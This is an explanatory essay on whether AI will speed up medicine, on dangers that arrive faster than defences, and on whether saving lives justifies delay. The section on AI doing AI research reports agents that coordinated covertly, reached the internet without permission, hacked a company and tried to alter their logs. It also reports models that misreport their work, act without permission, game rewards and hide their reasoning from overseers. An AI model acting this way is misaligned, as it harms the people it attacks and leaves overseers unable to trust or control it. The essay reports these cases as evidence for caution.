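But the table's figures apply only if the drug works immediately, and they don't account for side effects. In the last row, about 365 people would take the drug for a year. If none of them had a particular side effect, doctors could be fairly sure only that it affects fewer than about one person in 120. To rule out a harm that affects one person in 1,000, about 3,000 people have to take the drug without experiencing that harm. If the harm takes two years to develop, they have to take the drug for two years. These requirements stay the same however well the drug works, and they matter most for medicines that healthy people would take for prevention.

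Teslo, a geneticist who campaigns for faster trials, objects that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Her example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Tests in rats without ovaries predict so well which drugs will work that 84% of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. But fractures are rare and unpredictable, so these trials still enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years. The trials cost $500 million to $1 billion, and only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

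This is a good reply to what Amodei said in the interview, since even a drug certain to prevent a fifth of fractures needs a huge trial to prove it. It is a weaker reply to his essay, because the essay is about the size of the effect. Much therefore depends on whether AI will find drugs that prevent 90% of cases or only more drugs that prevent 20%.

Some drugs already have effects that large. Works in Progress' *Cure all diseases* mentions an antiviral that prevents almost all HIV infections with one dose every six months. None of the 2,134 young women who received the drug, lenacapavir, in its first large prevention trial became infected. An independent committee judged the result so clear that it ended the comparison early. Even so, it took almost four years to get from the start of the trial in August 2021 to FDA approval for prevention in June 2025, although doctors had already tested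 the drug as a treatment. Recruiting thousands of volunteers and following them took most of that time.

### The COVID-19 vaccines as a test

Amodei's main example of speed is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which he says took nine months to approve and arguably should have taken about two. According to Asterisk's *From warp speed to 100 days*, the first human trial started 65 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The US authorised the first vaccine 270 days after the trial began, or 335 days after the sequence was published.

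This is the fastest large test of a new vaccine in history, and it shows that the whole process can be finished in a year. Moderna settled on its design within days, without the AI of 2026. Even if everything before the first injection had taken no time, the vaccine would have arrived only 1.24 times as fast. Asterisk attributes most of the delay to the trials, with regulatory review taking several weeks at the end.

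The effect was also very large, as Amodei's argument requires. In Pfizer and BioNTech's trial of about 43,000 people, 162 people given the placebo fell ill with COVID-19, compared with eight given the vaccine. But the FDA also wanted at least two months of safety data after the second dose for half the volunteers, which the companies could not have collected in two months, however well the vaccine worked.

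Several conditions that made the COVID-19 vaccines quick to develop won't apply to most drugs. *mRNA COVID-19 vaccines*, in the journal *RNA*, reports that the mRNA method rested on decades of laboratory and human data. The National Academies' *Protecting human health through biotechnology breakthroughs and platforms* adds that US agencies had funded mRNA programmes before 2020, that a government trial network was ready for phase 3, and that mRNA vaccines were easier to make in bulk than many biological products. Governments also paid for doses before anyone knew whether they would work. Most importantly, COVID-19 was spreading so fast that thousands of volunteers were exposed to the virus within weeks, whereas a trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's has to wait for healthy people to lose their memory.

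Challenge trials could have avoided part of the wait, because doctors deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* reports that the campaign group 1DaySooner found 38,000 people in 166 countries who wanted to take part. Researchers ran one such trial, but only after regulators had approved several vaccines. Amodei's two months would probably have required either a challenge trial or a decision based on immune responses, because no phase 3 trial had begun by then. Challenge trials suit infections that are short and rarely dangerous for young adults, but using them for cancer would be unethical.

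### Why ageing is hardest

Ageing causes much of the illness that Amodei wants to end, and he expects AI to let people live to about 150. TechSpot reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has gone further and said AI could eventually make death a choice. As evidence, Amodei cites some drugs that extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50% and some turtles that live for 200 years. This suggests that biology permits longer lives, but not that anyone could show within a decade that a treatment provides them, since someone who is 70 today won't reach 150 until 2106.

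A trial wouldn't have to last that long, because a drug that slows ageing should lower the death rate much sooner. In rich countries, about 2% of 70-year-olds die each year, and the death rate roughly doubles every eight years after that. Suppose a drug halves the speed of ageing from the day people start taking it, so their death rate doubles every sixteen years instead. After two years, it would be only 8% lower than it would have been without the drug. By the same statistical standard as before, a trial of 10,000 people would need about seven years to detect the difference. If the drug slowed ageing by a fifth, the trial would need about twelve years.

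A treatment that repaired existing damage could show results much faster. If it halved the death rate immediately, a trial of 10,000 people would be enough to detect the effect in about seven months. The benefits of the most ambitious kind of anti-ageing medicine would therefore be the easiest to test. But existing drugs that extend lifespan in animals mostly seem to slow ageing rather than repair damage, so researchers can't count on trials this short.

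The alternative is a biomarker, a measurement that predicts how long a patient will live. Amodei guesses that reliable biomarkers of ageing may be the most important thing the field needs, because they would let researchers finish each experiment in months. Some existing biomarkers estimate a person's age from chemical marks on DNA. Amodei adds that a drug must not be able to improve the biomarker without also improving health.

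That condition is hard to meet. People with more HDL ("good") cholesterol generally have fewer heart attacks, and Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib raised HDL by 72%. But in a trial of about 15,000 people that ended in 2006, patients who took the drug had a 58% higher death rate than those who did not. HDL predicted heart disease well in untreated people, but raising it with torcetrapib didn't help patients. In HIV, by contrast, the amount of virus in the blood predicts illness so reliably that regulators have accepted it for decades as evidence that a drug works, and new treatments arrived much sooner as a result.

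Researchers need treatments that change both a biomarker of ageing and how long people live to show that the biomarker behaves like HIV levels and not like HDL, so the first trials still have to run for years. AI could shorten that wait by analysing stored blood from old trials of drugs that did lower death rates. If the biomarker improved in the patients who took those drugs, that would be decent evidence for using it. But a new drug might work differently, so its makers would still need to follow patients for years after approval.

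### Making trials faster

Teslo argues that changing the rules would speed up trials more than AI would. Regulators can let companies use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement, such as HIV levels, that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Qualifying bone density as a surrogate in osteoporosis took 12 years. According to Teslo, the science was ready, but competing companies held the data, nobody had much reason to pay for work that would benefit everyone, and the approval process was long and unclear. AI could help find surrogates, but it can't analyse data that companies won't share.

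Shorter trials also attract investment. A 2015 study that Teslo cites compared blood cancers, where about 92% of FDA approvals rely on surrogates, with solid tumours, where about half do. Blood cancers drew 112% more private research investment. The study estimated that getting a treatment to market one year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%. If AI produces many good drugs while trials stay the same, companies will probably favour diseases whose treatments can be tested quickly, and conditions like ageing will fall further behind.

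Teslo recommends Australia's system for early trials. An ethics committee reviews the science and safety, and the researchers then notify the regulator instead of waiting for its permission. The regulator can still inspect or stop a trial. Industry leaders told her that it takes about half as long to start giving patients drugs in trials there as in the United States. This system would let researchers collect human data sooner, though it wouldn't shorten the years of follow-up in phase 3. Teslo thinks AI needs that data to predict which drugs will work, since most of its training data now come from cells and animals.

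Very rare diseases need different rules because they may have too few patients for a normal trial. In early 2025, a team created a gene-editing treatment for a single baby in six months, as OpenAI recounts. The FDA introduced a pathway for ultra-rare diseases in February 2026, according to Coller (2026) in *Fortune*. Accepting weaker evidence is much easier to justify for a child who would otherwise die than for a pill that hundreds of millions of healthy people might take to prevent heart disease.

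With surrogates, quicker starts and larger effects, trials of two or three years look achievable for many serious diseases. If trials took three years instead of the 7.5 in the timetable, a drug would go from target to approval in a little over four years, allowing two rounds in a decade. That would be much faster than today, but still far slower than the one-year cycle that Amodei's forecast requires.

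### Access to treatments

Approved drugs still have to reach patients. Amodei argues that medicine has an unusually good record of this, because people generally do use drugs once they exist, even though developing them is too cumbersome. Vaccines are an example. By OpenAI's count, vaccines against 14 diseases have saved 154 million lives in 50 years. But Amodei accepts that eradicating infectious disease will depend on poverty and inequality as well as on science.

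COVID-19 vaccines spread unevenly even though demand was worldwide. By the end of 2021, a year after the first authorisations, more than half of the world's population had received a dose, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had. Lenacapavir went on sale in the United States at about $28,000 a year, while manufacturers have agreed to sell generic versions for $40 a year in 120 poorer countries from 2027. This gap suggests that the high price reflects patents and bargaining much more than the cost of making the drug.

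Heart disease shows why discovery alone may not end an illness. Cheap drugs for high blood pressure, one of its main causes, have existed for decades. Yet the World Health Organization estimates that only about one in five adults with high blood pressure has it under control. Many of the rest have never been diagnosed, and others can't get the pills regularly or stop taking them. A better drug might help some of these people, especially if they needed it only twice a year, but they would still need their blood pressure measured.

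## The dangers of technologies arriving and spreading faster than defences

Faster research would produce new dangers more often, while governments, factories and hospitals might need about as long as before to respond. A defence that arrives after an attack or epidemic may help nobody, whereas a late medicine still helps the patients who are left.

### The missile crisis in 31 hours

MacAskill and Moorhouse also apply their compressed century to political events. If everything since 1925 had happened ten times as fast, the Second World War would have lasted about seven months. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, would have taken three months from its launch to the bombing of Hiroshima. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy would have had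 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, would have had less than an hour to dissuade his captain, who wrongly thought war had broken out, from firing a nuclear torpedo.

The table does the same for arms control, counting from the first atomic test in July 1945.

| Event | Actual time since the first test | Time at ten times the speed |
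| --- | --- | --- |
| The Soviet Union tests a bomb, 1949 | 4 years | 5 months |
| Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962 | 17 years | 21 months |
| Ban on all but underground nuclear tests, 1963 | 18 years | 22 months |
| Treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, 1968 | 23 years | 28 months |
| First treaty to abolish a class of nuclear missiles, 1987 | 42 years | 51 months |

The danger comes from technology speeding up while human thinking and negotiation do not. If everything sped up equally, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, people would think and negotiate ten times as fast, and history would take the same course in less time. Diplomats spent almost five years negotiating the test ban of 1963. If weapons research had gone ten times as fast while they worked at their usual pace, weapons would have advanced by almost fifty years during the talks, which is longer than the Cold War lasted. MacAskill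 and Moorhouse compare this to living through the last century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Robert Kennedy, who advised his brother during the Cuban missile crisis, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". Most of the president's advisers at first favoured bombing the missile sites, and they took several days to settle on a naval blockade. They didn't know that Soviet troops in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons. Waiting can also be a mistake, as it often is early in an epidemic, but faster technology would take away that choice.

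Some institutional delays look easy to shorten. In 2020 the FDA's outside advisers met to consider the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly in part because the agency has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. If technology moved ten times as fast, those 15 days would contain five months of progress at today's pace. Changing a notice period is much easier than speeding up how legislators, generals or voters come to understand something new and agree on what to do about it, even with good AI advisers.

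### Grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "grand challenge" for a development whose handling could change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. Nobody can measure such a change, so the threshold gives only a rough idea of scale. Their examples include new weapons of mass destruction, the rights of AI systems that may have feelings, and claims to resources in space.

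Many of these problems would come up eventually, however fast technology advanced. Waste heat is one example. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if fusion reactors produced half as much power as the sunlight that falls on Earth, the planet would warm by about 25°C, regardless of greenhouse gases. That would take about 5,000 times as much energy as people produce today. Energy production would take more than four centuries to reach that level if it grew 2% a year, but only about twelve years if self-copying factories doubled it every year. Governments would then need a worldwide limit on energy use well before the twelve years were up.

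During fast growth, a country that ignores safety or environmental rules could also pull ahead of one that follows them, which would put pressure on every other country to ignore them too. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that many such decisions would come close together, and that people can't leave them all to a future superintelligent AI because some will come up before it exists. They don't argue that rapid progress would be worse overall than ordinary progress.

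### Viruses, vaccines and software

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan and colleagues describe a mismatch between attack and defence. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads on its own, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person. Even if AI helped both sides equally with design, defenders would still have that work to do.

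Suppose a new threat of this kind appears once a decade, and it takes a year to protect most people against it. The world is then exposed for one year in ten. If research goes ten times as fast, a new threat appears every year and the world is always exposed, even though each defence takes no longer than before. To cut exposure back to a tenth of the time, defenders would have to protect most people within about five weeks of each threat appearing. It took about a year for half the world to receive a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, so a year is not a pessimistic estimate.

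Some defences work against many threats at once, so people can put them in place before any particular threat exists. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend stockpiles of protective equipment, indoor lamps whose ultraviolet light kills germs, and systems that detect unfamiliar diseases early. But governments have to pay for these defences before they can see the danger, and building them is the kind of physical work that AI will speed up last.

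The order in which abilities arrive also matters. Chan and colleagues warn that AI models capable of advanced biology could appear before their developers have good safeguards against misuse. A six-month delay in safeguards matters more if five years of progress happen in that time.

Computer security ought to be easier to defend because a software fix is as easy to copy as an attack. Chan and colleagues think attackers and defenders could both move at the speed of AI and keep pace with each other. Defenders also have a clear advantage, because a company can have AI search its software for flaws before anyone else sees it.

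But human organisations can still slow defenders down, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge in a note. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. Many organisations still hadn't installed it in May, when malicious software called WannaCry used the flaw to spread around the world, and British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. Unlike attackers, defenders may need to test a fix for side effects and find a quiet weekend to restart their machines. So cyber defence could keep pace wherever updates install themselves, but hospitals that run old equipment could remain exposed, much like countries waiting for vaccines.

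### The black ball

All of these examples involve dangers that people can already imagine. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom asks whether some future invention might destroy civilisation by default. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, which would be an invention that destroys civilisation in this way.

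Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. A real atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which happen to be very hard to produce. In the alternative history, anyone could make a bomb from a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could try to ban physics or confiscate glass, but Bostrom thinks many cities would be destroyed even in the optimistic version.

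More exactly, the hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By this he means a world like the present one, where:

- police can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from carrying out illegal acts;
- countries have no reliable way to solve global problems when their vital interests conflict;
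- people and states have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He counts an event as devastation if it kills at least 15% of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade.

Bostrom identifies four ways that a technology could do this, and only one of them involves terrorists or madmen.

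| What goes wrong | Who causes the harm | Bostrom's illustration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mass destruction becomes easy | Any individual or small group | A nuclear bomb made from household materials |
| Striking first becomes safe or profitable | A few powerful states | A way to find and destroy all of an enemy's missile submarines |
| Small harms add up | Millions of ordinary people | A climate several times as sensitive to carbon dioxide |
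| An experiment has a hidden danger | Well-meaning researchers | A physics experiment that converts ordinary matter into a destructive form |

The last possibility has a partial precedent. Before the first atomic test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it could not. But they predicted that a hydrogen bomb tested in 1954 would yield 4 to 8 megatons, and it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute.

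### Testing the hypothesis

Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question and says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The historical record is weak evidence about whether a future technology could destroy civilization. Bostrom calls such a technology a "black ball" and says we have avoided one through luck, not careful policy. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, replies that luck is notoriously hard to prove. That is fair, but our survival doesn't show that developing new technologies is safe either, since no one would be left to observe the opposite outcome. Past technologies are also a poor guide to those that are still a century of research away.

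Ćirković's larger objection is that technologies build on one another, so invention is not a random draw. Researchers could map which technologies lead to which others and identify dangerous lines of development before anyone reaches them. He compares this to a good mechanic knowing which parts of a car tend to fail without knowing every detail of each part.

The history of nuclear physics suggests how much warning such a map could give. In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, one of the world's leading physicists, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A map that Rutherford drew that week would have left out the bomb. By 1940, physicists had a fairly good idea of what a bomb would require, five years before anyone built one. A map drawn then could have given some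 warning, but with research ten times as fast, those five years would shrink to six months. A published map would also guide people who wanted the dangerous technology. Szilard faced this problem when he tried to persuade colleagues not to publish, because he couldn't explain why without spreading the idea.

The hypothesis also depends on how many people would use such a weapon. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if they could, which is over 8,000 people worldwide. Ćirković objects that this group isn't fixed. He thinks totalitarian rule creates such people, so the surveillance Bostrom considers a possible remedy could produce more of the people it is supposed to catch. His main example is a fictional scientist, Ye Wenjie in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to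 death.

The objection is plausible, but Bostrom's reasoning about numbers limits how much it can matter. Nobody knows whether devastating civilisation with a future weapon would take a hundred thousand attackers, a hundred, or one; it might be any of these. If each power of ten is about equally likely, halving the number of potential attackers covers less than a third of one power of ten in a range of several. Bostrom estimates that this would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. By the same reasoning, repression that doubled the number of attackers would raise the risk by a similarly small amount. It would have to multiply their number many times over to outweigh effective surveillance. The reasoning also weakens the case for Ćirković's own proposal to shrink the group through deradicalisation.

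The hypothesis concerns the level of technology, not how fast it rises. If a black ball lies 300 years of progress away, people will reach it at any speed unless they stop. But the world order that Bostrom describes could change over 300 years, and so could defences. Compressing those centuries into a decade or two would mean facing the same technology with roughly today's police forces and treaties. That is a reason to prefer slower progress if civilisation is slowly getting better at handling danger, but there is a reason to prefer faster progress if it is getting worse.

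### Wide access or narrow access

Proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to more people or states, makes misuse more likely even if almost everyone is trustworthy. Suppose ten governments have a weapon and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of using it in any year. The chance that at least one uses it that year is about 1%. If a million people have it instead, and each is a thousand times less likely to use it than a government, the yearly chance rises to about 63%.

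The case for narrow access is strongest when a single attack could destroy civilisation. Bostrom imagines a weapon that five moderately skilled people could make in a year. If it is a small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If it is a biological agent that could kill billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. Deterrence doesn't help against people who are willing to die. Cutting the number of people with access by half, or even by nine tenths, would leave most of the danger in place, so access would have to be very narrow to prevent it.

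Those who favour wide access fear the people who would control AI if access were restricted. Dictators need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that a ruler with loyal AI systems and robots would need neither, and could also use AI to find dissenters. Because rulers can store and copy a perfectly loyal AI, unlike a human general, such a regime could last much longer than any before it.

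Rapid growth would make a small lead more valuable. In a toy example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, two countries follow the same path of ever-faster growth, but one starts slightly ahead. The leader's economy is 20 times as large as the other's at one point and about 150 times as large one time step later. Chan and colleagues expect a similar effect in military research and add that rivals who anticipate it might attack first. Wide access reduces that danger by preventing anyone from getting so far ahead.

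Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that openly available AI models trail the best closed ones by four months. If progress were ten times faster, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at today's rate, giving the leader a much larger advantage over everyone else. Yet defenders would still have only four months to prepare before the same abilities became available to anyone who wanted them.

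Neither side's argument covers every technology. Narrow access doesn't prevent a war between the few states that have a weapon, which is the danger in Bostrom's example of a safe first strike. Wide access protects well against tyranny when the technology is a general tool, such as AI that can check a government's accounts or argue a legal case, but poorly when the technology is a disease, because a second group able to spread the same disease can't counteract the first. Access should probably be divided by use, with general abilities open to many people and a small number of weapon-related abilities open to very few. That requires developers to separate the two, which may be hard for an AI that is very good at biology in general.

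Bostrom's most general remedy is for a state to watch its citizens closely enough to catch anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction, which he argues is necessary to stop every potential attacker. He describes a device with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear around the neck. He says the arguments against this may be important but leaves them for elsewhere. The choice can become difficult because anyone who controlled such a system would have the kind of power that supporters of wide access fear.

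### When AI does the research on AI

Keeping the most powerful AI inside a few companies protects people only if those companies can control it. Chan and colleagues argue that control becomes harder as AI takes over AI research. People who no longer do the work get fewer chances to notice problems, and over time they lose the expertise to fix them. An AI system with goals of its own could also influence how the company trains that system's successors, so one undetected failure could carry over into later models.

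An incident in 2026 showed that part of this is already possible. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 AI agents to work on security tests, each supposedly cut off from the others. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents communicated through a makeshift message board and got access to the internet without permission. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information, and tried to alter the records of what they had done. OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks, but it hadn't asked them to attack a real business or hide the evidence.

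In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest with users than the previous model about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to go ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

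The cancellation is encouraging because OpenAI found a problem in testing and gave up a launch to deal with it. But it is also evidence that a more capable model can be less trustworthy, so people can't assume that safety will improve along with capability. Zeff reports that OpenAI expects its future models to be more capable still. The decision also applied only to the release. AI that does research is used inside the company, often months before customers see it, and cancelling a launch doesn't by itself change that.

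*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

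According to Mills, one cause is that developers train models by rewarding good results, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, sometimes by getting round safety measures. The other is that developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning, but the most advanced models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version. One researcher said that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

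The sources are anonymous, "many employees" is imprecise, and they disagree about whether the problem can be solved. Still, public statements from the same companies express similar concern. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September that AI development is "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", quoting an essay by Amodei. The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) notes that both Altman and Amodei called for a slower pace that month. These people have a large financial interest in selling AI quickly, which makes their worry more credible than an outsider's.

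In reply to Mills, OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt its own interests, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

An intelligence explosion would leave much less time for safety checks. In Chan and colleagues' 17-month forecast, a three-month safety review would take less time than the first doubling of software efficiency but six times as long as the ninth. The company would then have to pause for the review, shorten it, or let AI carry it out.

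AI could do much of the safety work. Chan and colleagues note that AI has already found better solutions than human experts to one safety research problem, and it can read far more records than people can. But they say nobody yet knows how to rely on AI to oversee AI. Safety research may also benefit less from AI than capability research does. Researchers can usually measure whether a model has become faster or scores higher, but a model that has learned to hide its bad behaviour gets the same test results as one that behaves well.

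### Slow experiments also slow weapons

If laboratories and factories slow the development of new medicines, they should slow the development of new weapons too. Chan and colleagues accept that such delays could occur even with AI far more capable than people. They add that AI could become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman at everything, which would give governments some time to adapt.

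The history of terrorism gives this argument some support. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had trained scientists and plenty of money, but it spent years trying to make biological weapons and never produced one that worked. The cult struggled with practical laboratory work as well as with knowledge, so an AI adviser would have solved only part of its problem. How large a part is one of the most important unknowns in the subject.

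Slow testing and review can delay defenders more than attackers. More than half of the time it takes to develop a drug goes on human trials and regulatory review, which protect patients. A person who wants to hurt people can skip both. States test their weapons carefully because they have to rely on them, so slow experiments probably hold back armies more than they hold back small groups.

Progress can also strengthen defences, sometimes permanently. According to Bostrom, many nuclear strategists believe that the Cold War became more stable in the mid-1960s, when both sides could be confident of striking back after a surprise attack. Submarines armed with nuclear missiles, then a new weapon, were particularly important because an enemy could hardly hope to find them all.

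Some defences could make war more likely. If one country developed a missile shield that worked, it could attack without fearing retaliation. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that its rivals might therefore strike before the shield was ready. Protective technologies that can't help anyone attack, such as disease detection or better air filters, look safest to speed up.

Faster progress might reduce the total danger by shortening the time people are exposed to it. After the first Soviet bomb, it took about 15 years for submarines and other measures to make a surprise attack pointless. If the risk of nuclear war was 1% a year, the total risk over that period was about 14%. If progress had been ten times faster, the period would have lasted 18 months, and the same annual risk would have added up to 1.5%.

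The annual risk would probably have risen, because leaders would have faced a new weapon or a new crisis ten times as often and had less time to think about each one. Faster progress lowers the total risk only if the annual risk rises by a smaller factor than the speed of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a technology explosion to raise the annual risk of global catastrophe significantly for many years, but they don't estimate by how much. The argument for hurrying also requires the dangerous period to end. Bostrom points out that there may never be an adequate defence against some weapons, in which case developing them sooner only means living with the danger for longer.

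## Whether the lives saved by speed outweigh the added risk

People who want AI to advance quickly often point to how many people already die. About 62 million people die each year, or 170,000 a day, many from diseases that better medicine might prevent. If AI would bring cures, delaying it by a year means that people die who would otherwise have lived. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, supports acceleration largely because he expects faster medical progress and greater prosperity to help billions of people alive today.

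The opposing argument is that faster research could kill everyone by leading to weapons, wars or loss of control. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would almost certainly kill everyone, and they want a worldwide ban on it. Even a 1% chance of killing 8.2 billion people amounts to 82 million expected deaths, more than the number of people who die from all causes in a year.

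### A break-even calculation

Suppose only people now alive count, and AI, if it goes well, prevents nearly all deaths from then on. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, so a year's delay would mean the deaths of about 0.75% of the people now alive, while extinction would kill everyone. A year's delay therefore saves lives on balance if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9%.

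The exact threshold is a little lower, because some of the people who die during the wait would have died in the catastrophe anyway:

reduction needed = 0.75% × (1 − risk that remains after the delay)

If the remaining risk is 50%, a reduction of 0.38 points is enough.

A delay also can't remove more risk than there is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% should wait little more than a year, even for perfect safety, while someone who puts it at 20% could accept more than 20 years if the delay removed the whole risk. Much of the disagreement about pausing AI comes from different estimates of the risk, not different values.

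If cures would take 20 years to spread, delaying AI by a year could push the whole timetable back by a year. That would eventually cause about as many deaths as a year's delay to cures that all came at once, but the deaths would be spread over two decades. Delay would cause fewer deaths if some people would die even with the best AI, or if something other than AI is holding the cures back. Drug companies already have more candidates than they can afford to test, so a one-year pause in AI might delay cures by only a few months.

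Counting years of life instead of lives also changes the result. Most people who die in an ordinary year are old, and curing one disease often leaves them to die of another. Ending all cancer deaths would add only about three years to life expectancy in a rich country. If AI gives the patients it saves 15 more years on average, while extinction takes 40 years from the average person, each death from delay counts for less than half as much as a death from extinction. But if success gave everyone many centuries of life, both kinds of death would take away about the same number of years, and the threshold would return to roughly 0.75 points.

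| Assumption | Fall in extinction risk that justifies a one-year delay |
| --- | --- |
| Success prevents nearly all deaths | 0.75 points |
| Success prevents half of deaths | 0.38 points |
| Saved patients gain 15 years, extinction takes 40 | 0.28 points |
| A one-year pause delays cures by four months | 0.25 points |

The years of life gained by delay matter even if catastrophe is certain. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *guys i might be an e acc* imagines a ten-year pause that only postpones extinction. The pause wouldn't reduce the number of deaths, since everyone dies either way, but it would give the world about 80 billion more years of life.

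### If future generations count

All of these thresholds ignore people who haven't been born. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many people could live if civilisation spread through our local supercluster of galaxies. If each star supported ten billion people, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction should take priority over speed, even though the losses from delay seem to make an overwhelming case for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would sacrifice at most 1% of what the future could contain, whereas extinction would sacrifice all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years. A one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by only a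 ten-millionth of a percentage point.

On this view, the decision to wait depends on whether waiting lowers the total risk of extinction, including the risk from nuclear war or engineered diseases during the wait. The 62 million deaths a year hardly affect the answer. A delay that made AI slightly safer but left the world exposed to a larger danger would therefore be a mistake.

The conclusion depends on counting people who never exist as a loss comparable to people who die. Many philosophers reject this and hold that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. Bostrom accepted in 2003 that utilitarians who hold this view would have to balance safety against speed, because advanced technology could save people alive today only if it arrived soon enough.

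### Russian roulette or surgery?

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out that balance. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, and counts only people who already exist. Without superintelligence, he assumes, they have 40 years left on average. If it goes well, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately then beats never launching it if the chance (x) that it kills everyone satisfies:

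(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% limit comes from comparing launching now with never launching, but few people who want a delay want it to be permanent. If waiting five years would cut the risk from 90% to 10%, launching now would be much worse than waiting, even though 90% is below the limit.

Bostrom's other models allow for waiting. In the simplest, the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year as safety research advances, and waiting pays as long as:

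p × (r + m₀) > m₀ − m₁

Here p is the current risk, r is the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the left side is 2.6% and the right side is 2.4%. Waiting is therefore only slightly better than launching immediately, and the best delay is about eight months.

But that result relies on a death rate more than three times the real one. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5% a year because that rate gives an average of 40 years left to live. In reality, few people will die in the next several years and many will die decades later. A rate of 2.5% would mean over 200 million deaths a year now, whereas Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million. With the real rate of 0.75%, the same formula gives much longer delays.

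| Risk at the start | Yearly fall in risk | Best delay in Bostrom's table | Best delay with a 0.75% death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9 years | 20 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |

The longest delays in the last column are somewhat too long, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. If that rate rises to 0.95% over ten years, the 11-year delay becomes about nine years, which is still much longer than eight months.

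Bostrom's more detailed model is more convincing. It assumes that safety research progresses fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study the system itself. In one version, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for a year, and then 5% a year. With a starting risk of 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years, which cuts the risk to about 10%. Another year would remove only about half a percentage point, too little to justify the wait even at the real death rate. He therefore recommends going "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly, then pausing before using it fully.

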